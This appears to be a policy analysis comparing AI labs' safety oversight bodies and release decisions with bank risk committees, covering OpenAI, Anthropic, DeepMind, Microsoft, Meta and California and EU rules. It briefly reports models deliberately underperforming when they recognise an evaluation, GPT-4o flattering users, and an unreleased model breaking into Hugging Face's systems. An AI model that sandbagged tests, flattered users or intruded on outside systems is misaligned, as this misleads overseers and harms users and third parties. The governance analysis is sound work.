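OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of senior employees, resembles a management risk committee that can advise but not decide. If a new model reaches the High capability threshold for cyberattacks, staff write one report on what it can do and another on its safeguards. The group reviews both and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. He can release the model even if the group wants more work done first. The board can reverse his decision if the directors learn of the disagreement in time.

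The group's advice matters only if its members are willing to disagree with the company's leaders. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, those leaders appointed the members for one-year terms. The April 2025 version did not name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out at the time. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. Without a list of members, outsiders can't tell how many come from teams that want models released, or whether any member has the standing to object.

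It is also unclear how many specialists prepare the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Moving the same specialists into other departments might not reduce testing, but it could leave some of them reporting to managers who have a launch date to meet.

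### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors sat on it: Bret Taylor, who was the chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined as the tenth member in June.

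The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes and recommended, among other changes, that the committee itself become independent. OpenAI accepted this recommendation in September 2024. Altman and the other employees left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

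Managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it receives regular reports on models before and after release. It also approves the criteria that a model must meet before launch. The power to approve criteria could matter more than the power to delay, because directors can use it before a launch date puts pressure on everyone. But its value largely depends on how exact the criteria are, because a committee that approves a rule requiring "adequate" safeguards leaves the difficult decision to whoever applies the rule.

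### The promises to California and Delaware

In October 2025, it became harder for OpenAI to withdraw the committee's powers. OpenAI wanted to reorganise to raise money more easily, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made safety oversight part of their agreements to allow the reorganisation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations.

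The committee belongs to the foundation's board but also oversees the company. Delaware's attorney general said it could require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release, so the executives who apply those thresholds can't use them to overrule the committee.

Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, notes that the agreement names only Kolter and Bonta. The committee is less separate from the company than this arrangement suggests, because its three other members at the time also sat on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards.

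Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. One of these powers, he said, is to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request sounds weaker than an order, though he may have been speaking loosely. He would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has stopped any models or approved them all.

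Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, called himself cautiously optimistic, especially if the committee could hire its own staff. He also thought the commitments might turn out to be "just words on paper". But OpenAI made them to public officials with the power to investigate, and it can't revise them as easily as its own framework.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

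The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Like Kolter, he can observe the company's board but cannot vote on it.

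The announcement mentions only Kolter and Christiano as members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all remained, the committee has five members: two machine learning researchers, a technology executive, a general and a lawyer. Together they would know much more about AI than Silicon Valley Bank's directors knew about interest rate risk. A director who has trained models is less likely to accept a vague answer about test results.

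Christiano also works for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not work there on anything that concerns OpenAI or on any model evaluation. The government's testing programme has in effect lost an expert to OpenAI's committee.

He isn't joining because he thinks the danger is under control. In Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the risk to grow. If r is the average annual risk in the second and third years:

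(1 − 4%) × (1 − r)^2 = 1 − 15%, so r ≈ 6%

Christiano offers the numbers as a rough expression of his beliefs and did not derive them from a model. They cover the whole industry, and he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. A committee at one company could therefore do its job perfectly and still leave much of the danger in place. Still, he argues that a single developer can do a good deal by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about risk. He also asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify, which is difficult while the committee's decisions stay confidential.

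### How much the directors can find out

Directors who meet occasionally and have no staff of their own depend on what managers and employees tell them. OpenAI's committee has regular contact with the company's safety teams, which gives it a second source of information, but this helps only if employees feel free to speak.

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council as the people responsible for overseeing safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed the three over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. They deny leaking to the press and believe they followed the norms for working with outside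 experts, though the company was still writing some of those norms.

Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and it can't show how other employees have reacted. It does contain some evidence that information had been reaching directors, since Balesni had discussed his work with board members as well as executives. If OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, it could still reduce the damage by setting out exactly what staff may share with outsiders, as the three ask. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share much less than the rules allow.

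Outside testers could give the directors information that doesn't pass through managers. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Their work could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff if they can take unwelcome results straight to the directors.

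### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The officer also interprets the policy, receives employees' reports of possible breaches and tells the board about serious ones. Before going ahead with a model that needed a formal assessment, the two inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body has to agree.

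Anthropic has a single Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes it clear whom a worried employee should tell. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he helps lead the research that produces the models he has to judge. A bank would try to give these jobs to different people. Kaplan presumably understands the models better than an outsider would and has enough standing to refuse a release. A more independent officer might lack both advantages.

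The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and may not directly own shares in the company. If the trustees concluded that managers were releasing models recklessly, they could choose directors willing to replace the chief executive. That threat is serious, but it works over months or years, and the trust has no vote on individual model releases.

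Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its October filing for the sale keeps the trust's power to elect most of the board, as Fortune (October 2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* On almost every other question, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore have little power to press for faster or slower releases.

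The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against trustees who behave badly. It also makes the trust less secure when shareholders have a strong reason to end it.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under its 2025 framework, when tests show that a model may be close to a dangerous level, staff write a plan for dealing with the risk. The plan then goes for approval to one or more of DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) The framework doesn't specify which council must approve which plan. At Commonwealth Bank,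 two board committees with overlapping members each failed to follow up the same audit findings, so having several councils is reassuring only if one of them is clearly responsible.

Microsoft's 2025 framework is the most like a bank's. The staff who assess a model send their results to the executives in charge of AI governance, with a recommendation that must explain why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Those executives or their delegates make the final decision. Internal audit and the board oversee the process as they do the rest of the company. The weak point is that a delegate could be quite junior to the person who wants the release.

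At Meta, reviewers from several disciplines examine the risk assessment, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The company's 2025 framework required it to stop developing a model that posed critical risk and not to release one that posed high risk. The framework did not name the members of the leadership team. Labs revise such frameworks about once a year, so a framework can go out of date almost as quickly as a committee's approval of a product.

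The table compares the main bodies at the five labs. The release procedures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta come from their 2025 frameworks.

| Body | Members | Independence | Own staff | Access to test results | Stop authority | Publication of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Senior employees, unnamed in the 2025 framework | None from management | Uses the company's safety teams | Direct | Advises only | Reports on tests and safeguards, but not its votes |
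| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors, chaired by Kolter | No executives, though some members have also sat on the company's board | None announced | Briefings, regular reports, contact with safety staff | Can delay or halt a release | Confidential |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two executives | None from management | Use the company's safety teams | Direct | Decide together | Summaries of the assessments behind releases |
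| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | May not directly own shares | Little public detail | Learns of important approvals before release | None over a single model; elects most directors | Its choices of directors |
| Google DeepMind: three councils | Senior staff of DeepMind and Google | None from management | Use the company's safety teams | Through the plans they review | Approve or reject the plan | Reports on models, but not the councils' votes |
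| Microsoft: executives in charge of AI governance | Executives or their delegates | None from management, but subject to internal audit | Use the company's responsible AI staff | Test results with a recommendation | Final decision | General information about capabilities and limits |
| Meta: leadership team | Senior leaders, unnamed in the framework | None from management | Uses the company's reviewers | Risk assessments | Final decision | Information about released models |

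### An insider's complaint about expertise

Most members of these bodies are AI researchers, technology executives or lawyers. David Robinson thinks this is a mistake. He explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", and complained, among other things, of a lack of colleagues with practical experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or finance. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

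Robinson's main target is what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Simple arithmetic supports the first half of the argument. If each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 12 launches would be:

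1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Learning from live use suits a product like the lending assistant, whose faults a bank can repair. It works badly when a single failure could be catastrophic, as with a nuclear reactor meltdown. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

An engineer from a nuclear plant would know how to write down in advance what should trigger a shutdown and how to investigate a near miss, and she would be used to working under inspectors who can close the plant. Judging by the careers that OpenAI describes, nobody on its Safety and Security Committee has that background, although Nakasone has run large security operations. But a nuclear engineer wouldn't know why a language model deceives its testers, and she is used to machines whose physics she understands well. Robinson himself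 warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, which limits how much a lab could copy from another industry.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage safely, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This addresses the criticism that it moves too fast, but not the criticism about its expertise. The company could answer the second criticism fairly easily by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's members and their previous work. Robinson's account is the view of one person who left unhappy, but few outsiders can have seen as many launches as he did.

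### What the law requires

California and the European Union have both made rules about how labs organise responsibility for these risks. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they review risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house.

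SB 53 does not require a safety committee, an independent director or a named officer with authority to call a stop. It works by making a company's own promises enforceable, so it constrains a lab less if the lab has promised little. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full duties and a trivial sum for the largest.

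The law may do more to improve the flow of information. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors at Silicon Valley Bank or Credit Suisse might have benefited from such a channel. But a quarterly report would arrive too late to affect a launch planned for the following week.

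The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific about who should do what. It applies to models that could pose risks on the scale of a whole society, and its division of duties closely resembles the three lines model. A company that signs must assign four kinds of responsibility:

- overseeing how the company manages the risk, for example through a board committee
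- owning the risk, which falls to executives and the managers of research or product teams
- supporting and monitoring the work on risk, under at least one executive who does not also run research or product development
- checking that the whole arrangement works, for example through internal audit

The third of these would rule out giving that job to a chief science officer who also runs research, though a company could assign it to another executive and keep its existing officer. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it sets the criteria itself.

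Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused. The EU's AI Act binds all five, and the code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI has written a separate document for these legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the public summary that the European code calls for. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. An employee checking whether a launch needs more testing may now have to consult two documents, one of which the company is rewriting.

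## Which bank findings should carry over to AI labs

Europe's code of practice asks AI labs to divide responsibility for risk much as banks do. That will help only if oversight works in roughly the same way at a lab as at a bank, which nobody has tested directly. The case for expecting it to is an argument by analogy:

1. How well a body oversees risk depends on its authority, information, expertise and incentives more than on its industry.
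2. Safety bodies at AI labs face the same pressures from revenue and rivals as risk committees at banks.
3. Safety bodies at AI labs should therefore fail in the same ways.

### Does the industry matter?

Most of the evidence about authority, information, expertise and incentives comes from banks, and comparisons among banks can't show that the findings hold in other industries. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, wants AI companies to adopt the three lines model but doubts that findings from other industries carry over. He notes that AI companies focus unusually heavily on research and that a general-purpose technology creates a wider range of risks than most products do. A credit committee can specialise in borrowers, while a lab's committee may have to assess a model's virology and hacking capabilities in the same meeting.

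These are good reasons to think that a lab needs different experts from a bank, but not that it could manage without expertise or authority. There is also a little evidence from technology companies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the case of Axon, which makes Tasers and had an ethics board of outside advisers. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The board had neither the information nor the authority to object in time. By contrast, an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These anecdotes can't establish that what matters at banks matters elsewhere too, but they suggest it does.

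AI could be harder to oversee than most of what bankers face because a model, unlike a mortgage, can change its behaviour when examined. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which advanced models recognised an evaluation and deliberately underperformed. The nearest parallel at a bank is a client like Archegos, which probably misled Credit Suisse about its positions. This is still a problem of information, so it fits the premise, but a lab's committee could see every test result and still be misled about what a model can do.

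### Do labs face the same pressures?

Labs compete on speed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. Schuett and colleagues note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that a pause would cost a lab so much that the people who judge its safeguards have strong incentives to find them adequate. Credit Suisse's risk staff were in much the same position when they had to judge how much margin Archegos would tolerate.

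Labs might resist these pressures better than banks because many of their founders set out to make AI safe, but that mission can also add to the pressure. Someone who believes that a careless rival will otherwise win has a moral reason to launch early as well as a commercial one, while a loan officer has no similar moral reason to approve a mortgage. The commercial reason may also be stronger at labs, since a lab that fell a few months behind could lose far more than Credit Suisse earned from Archegos.

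Even if both premises are true, we can infer from them how labs' oversight bodies are likely to fail but not how often, because the most detailed accounts come from banks that had already got into trouble. Labs also differ from banks in at least six ways that could affect how likely or harmful failures are.

### Which way the differences push

The same lapse in committee oversight should do more harm at an AI lab than at a bank. A bank's supervisor can read its committees' minutes and order changes, and the bank's capital absorbs losses when oversight fails. The European Commission can fine labs, but in the United States, Mehta writes, neither of the two agencies he would ask to collect reports of dangerous models has the power to demand them. In a banking panic, a central bank can lend freely to stop the damage from spreading, but no one has a comparable way to contain the damage from a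 dangerous model.

The null result on mandated risk committees is also harder to apply to AI labs because supervisors were watching all the banks in that study, and labs have no supervisor. With fewer outsiders checking a lab's work, a good committee could make more difference there, but a bad one could also hide more. Lab directors would at least have more time to discuss the models, since they wouldn't spend half of each meeting on regulation.

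Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no part of the company. Suppose a release would earn a lab $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and courts would make the lab pay for a tenth of it:

Expected cost to the lab = 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

Expected cost to everyone = 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

A lab can gain from a release that leaves the world worse off. Deposit insurance creates a similar gap between a bank's interests and the public's, and it may have led expert directors to favour risk. The gap could be much larger at a lab. A global catastrophe would also harm the lab's executives and their families, but that should restrain only the executives who take the possibility seriously.

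Labs also have few past disasters from which to estimate the risk of future ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a risk estimate or a defined limit, a committee member who objects to a release has only an opinion to set against the product group's, which should make members more likely to defer to that group.

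Decisions at a lab are fewer and larger than at a bank. The risk managers Berg studied could refuse one mortgage among thousands without much fuss, and their bank could later count the defaults. At one major release every 110 days, a lab would take six years to make 20 releases. Even if all 20 went well, the true chance of a serious failure could be as high as 14% per release, because a run that good would still happen about one time in 20:

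(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 5%

The committee can give each release far more attention than a bank gives a loan, which is an advantage. But refusing a flagship model would be more like dropping Archegos than turning down a mortgage, so on balance this difference probably increases deference too.

People who build AI models often worry about the risks, which is less common among people who sell mortgages. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on 50 safety practices and found stronger support among those at labs than among those in academia or civil society. This worry should make people more willing to speak up. In a volunteer's dilemma with ten members, suppose the burden of objecting is a tenth of the benefit each member gets if someone objects. If worry doubles that benefit, the chance that nobody objects falls from 7.7% to 3.6%.

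This difference favours labs, though perhaps not by much. The survey covered specialists in safety and governance, not product managers, and Schuett sees a divide between product and safety teams at some labs. Commonwealth Bank took years to fix its money-laundering controls even though many people there were worried about them.

Finally, OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust, rather than shareholders, choose many of the labs' directors, who therefore have less reason to take risks on shareholders' behalf. But the German cooperative banks had no outside shareholders either, and those with more financial experts on their boards still took more risk.

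Legal control may also prove weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because its members felt he had withheld important information. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, he returned and some directors had to resign. Schuett treats this as a warning about how little directors can find out for themselves. The episode also suggests that staff who worry about the technology may still side with the chief executive.

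### Proposals to copy bank structures

Schuett proposes who would fill each role in the three lines model at a lab. Research leads would own the risks of their projects, under the executive in charge of research or products. Risk, legal and compliance staff would challenge them, and a chief risk officer would be the one person accountable for the process. Internal audit would report to the board. He advises against having a lab's existing safety or policy teams do the challenging, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

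Schuett's evidence mostly concerns how widely the model is used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he admits that his own case for it often depends on plausibility. He also reports four weaknesses that critics had seen in banks: bonuses rewarded profit over caution, risk staff were too close to the people they oversaw, risk staff often lacked the skill to challenge those people, and auditors varied in ability. The report on Archegos describes problems similar to the first three. According to GovAI's staff page *Jonas Freund*, which lists Schuett's papers under that name, he regularly advises AI companies, so some of them have presumably heard the proposal.

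The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The survey did not measure actual risk. Schuett argues that internal auditors could tell a lab's directors how far to trust executives' reports, and could give employees somewhere to report concerns. He concedes that auditors would slow releases, that executives might capture them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Audit also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on its findings, as the repeated Red reports at Commonwealth Bank showed.

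Gomez and colleagues argue that, in an audit of an AI lab, tests of the model itself give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, as models and methods of attack change. Findings about who can approve or stop a release stay valid longest and cost least to produce. That is a good reason to audit the approval process as well as the product when the technology changes between reviews. Gomez and colleagues also favour a chief auditor inside the lab who brings in outside specialists. They base these arguments on auditing standards, and there is almost no practice at labs to check them against. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, zero for internal audit.

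*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers because it is often unclear whether labs follow their own rules. Anthropic has committed to such reviews about once a year, but they cover only whether it followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that every required meeting took place without learning whether anyone there disagreed.

Schuett and colleagues explain that an external ethics board can bind a company by contract, though a company that breaks the contract faces only legal liability. An internal board gets information more easily, but managers can disband it. In 2023 the only binding ethics board they knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it several years ahead through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to use the budget as leverage. Schuett and colleagues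 conclude that a board's value depends mostly on whether its members are able and willing to do the job.

The 2023 expert survey is now mainly useful as history. Experts at the time agreed about testing models but had thought much less about how to organise the companies that build them. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, and on average 85% of them agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for dangerous-capability tests and outside audits of models. For enterprise risk management, the company-wide approach familiar at banks, 25.5% answered "I don't know", more than for any other practice.

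Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies on that question, using criteria adapted from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The median company scored 20% for governance. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 75% for governance, but only 39% for measuring and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that labs could adopt mature governance practices from other industries now, but that good methods of measuring risk may not exist yet.

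OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group and 90% for its board committee. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, as the researchers acknowledge. Since mandated committees did not measurably reduce risk at banks, a lab could well raise its score a lot without becoming safer.

Mehta would borrow from the rules on bank capital, under which riskier assets require more capital. In his scheme, a model that could do more damage would need more testing, tighter isolation and more independent audits. One of his measures adds up the hours that experts spend trying to break a model's safeguards, and multiplies each person's hours by a weight for independence and another for access. Suppose a lab's own testers spend 1,000 hours with full access (weight 1.0) but get only 0.3 for independence. Outside testers also spend 1,000 hours and get 1.0 for independence, but they can only send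 the model questions (weight 0.2):

Lab's own testers: 1,000 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 300

Outside testers: 1,000 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 200

If the lab let the outsiders retrain the model on their own data, their access weight would rise to 0.7 and their total to 700. So the lab would gain more from giving outsiders this access than from doubling its own testers' hours. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and has run no experiments.

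He also expects labs to game such scores, as banks have gamed theirs by choosing favourable assumptions. When banks use their own models to calculate the risk-weighted assets that determine their required capital, international rules now set a floor for the total at 72.5% of what a standard method gives. A similar floor might have stopped JPMorgan's new risk model from bringing reported value-at-risk under the $95 million limit in 2012. At 72.5% of the old model's $132 million, the reported figure would have been about $96 million.

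### Could labs comply only on paper?

Several of these researchers worry that labs will copy the form of bank oversight without the substance. Schuett fears a box-ticking approach to safety frameworks. He also cites Power's concern that companies may care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the audit finds. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the frameworks' wording on important decisions, including whether to pause development. They conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

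Mehta raises the objection that his own measures might import "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance, because labs lack the audited accounts, market prices and willing regulators that make bank ratios meaningful. He replies that he borrows the function of the bank rules, not their form, and that trial exercises would show whether the numbers mean anything. That is a reasonable research plan, but regulators shouldn't rely on the numbers until someone has run the trials.

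The bank evidence partly supports these critics, because banks wrote more about risk after the Dodd-Frank Act whether or not the law had changed their committees. But structures a company sets up for show can become useful later. A committee that never refuses anything still keeps minutes that an investigator can read, and California's attorney general can now enforce the promises a lab has made in its framework.

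### Six predictions

If the analogy between banks and AI labs holds, the predictions below should be true of the labs' oversight bodies. Evidence already exists on some of them, so each is paired with a result that would count against it. There have been so few major releases that a single exception would prove little.

The predictions about problems without an owner and about outdated approvals seem most likely to hold, because they depend least on how banks make money. The prediction about thresholds is the least certain, because loan officers couldn't change the mortgage bank's rule, whereas a lab can change its own thresholds.

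| Prediction | Bank evidence behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a lab has a safety committee says little about how often it delays or changes a release | Banks that had to set up a risk committee saw no measurable fall in risk | Labs with a committee delay or change risky releases clearly more often, even where the committee has little power |
| A body that can only advise gives way when its advice conflicts with a launch | Advisory committees at Silicon Valley Bank and Commonwealth Bank could not settle disputes about risk | Executives repeatedly postpone important launches on advice they were free to ignore |
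| Thresholds fixed in advance hold back more releases than judgement at the time of launch | Defaults fell when a fixed rule required a risk manager's approval | Labs relax or reinterpret their thresholds as soon as a model reaches them |
| Problems without a named owner reach senior people late | Commonwealth Bank took years to respond to failings that several units shared | Problems shared between teams reach directors as quickly as problems within one team |
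| More AI expertise makes a body more cautious only if the experts are independent of the people who want the release | Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before 2008 | Experts who report to the product or research groups demand as many changes as independent ones |
| Most serious incidents involve versions or uses of a model that nobody reviewed again after approval | TSB's technology staff dropped a planned test without telling the committee responsible | Most serious incidents involve a model in the form and use that the reviewers approved |

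## What the labs' safety bodies did when releases were at stake

### Advice that companies ignored or never asked for

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and comment on the company's uses of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the head of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. No product release depended on the council's advice, so the case tests none of the six predictions. But it shows how insecure an outside body is when the company that created it can dissolve it at will.

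In 2022, a majority of Axon's ethics board voted against even a small trial of Taser-equipped drones by police. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive decided to announce a larger plan to put the drones in schools. Members who heard about it shortly beforehand pleaded with the company to hold back, but it went ahead. Axon paused the project within days, as nine members, most of the board, were resigning. These members had not deferred to the company, but their votes did not bind it, and they put more pressure on it by resigning publicly.

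OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop the wider launch.

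OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an employee told one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. The case supports two of the predictions, because nobody had reviewed the model for this use and the problem reached the directors late. Two companies shared responsibility for telling the directors, much as two units of Commonwealth Bank had shared responsibility for its credit card insurance.

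In April 2025, OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users used. According to the company's account, published on 2 May, its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some of its own expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they say. It had also partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded flattery.

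OpenAI released the update on 25 April. By 27 April the flattery was obvious, and the next day the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision, but its account doesn't name the person or group that made it. The testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers, so the case fits the prediction that advice is overridden when a launch is at stake. It also shows how a change can look too small for a full review, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle. When David Robinson resigned, he criticised this habit of releasing first and repairing later. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

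### OpenAI slows its work on Astra

OpenAI first slowed its most advanced work in 2026 because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company paused some training for two weeks, including some for an upcoming model called Astra, then resumed smaller jobs under stricter controls. At a security conference in early August, an OpenAI engineer said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

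That week, new tests showed that Astra was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and published this conclusion the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

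Only a few days passed between the tests and the announcement. A quarterly committee that stopped accepting papers two weeks before each meeting would have taken about 60 days on average to hear about the results. People who could act between meetings must therefore have made the decision, or at least prepared it. OpenAI has not said who they were.

The episode partly supports the prediction that thresholds fixed in advance restrain labs more than judgement does. Staff knew from the framework which result mattered before anyone had a launch date to defend, and management acted while still unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold. But some of the pauses resulted from the break-in at Hugging Face and would probably have happened without any threshold. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experiments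 on hold.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests the delay may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that one company's temporary pause would not be enough to keep humans in charge.

### A model rated Critical goes on sale

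OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Anthropic, Meta and Google all updated their leading models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pressure from rivals was therefore strong, although nothing shows that it determined the release date.

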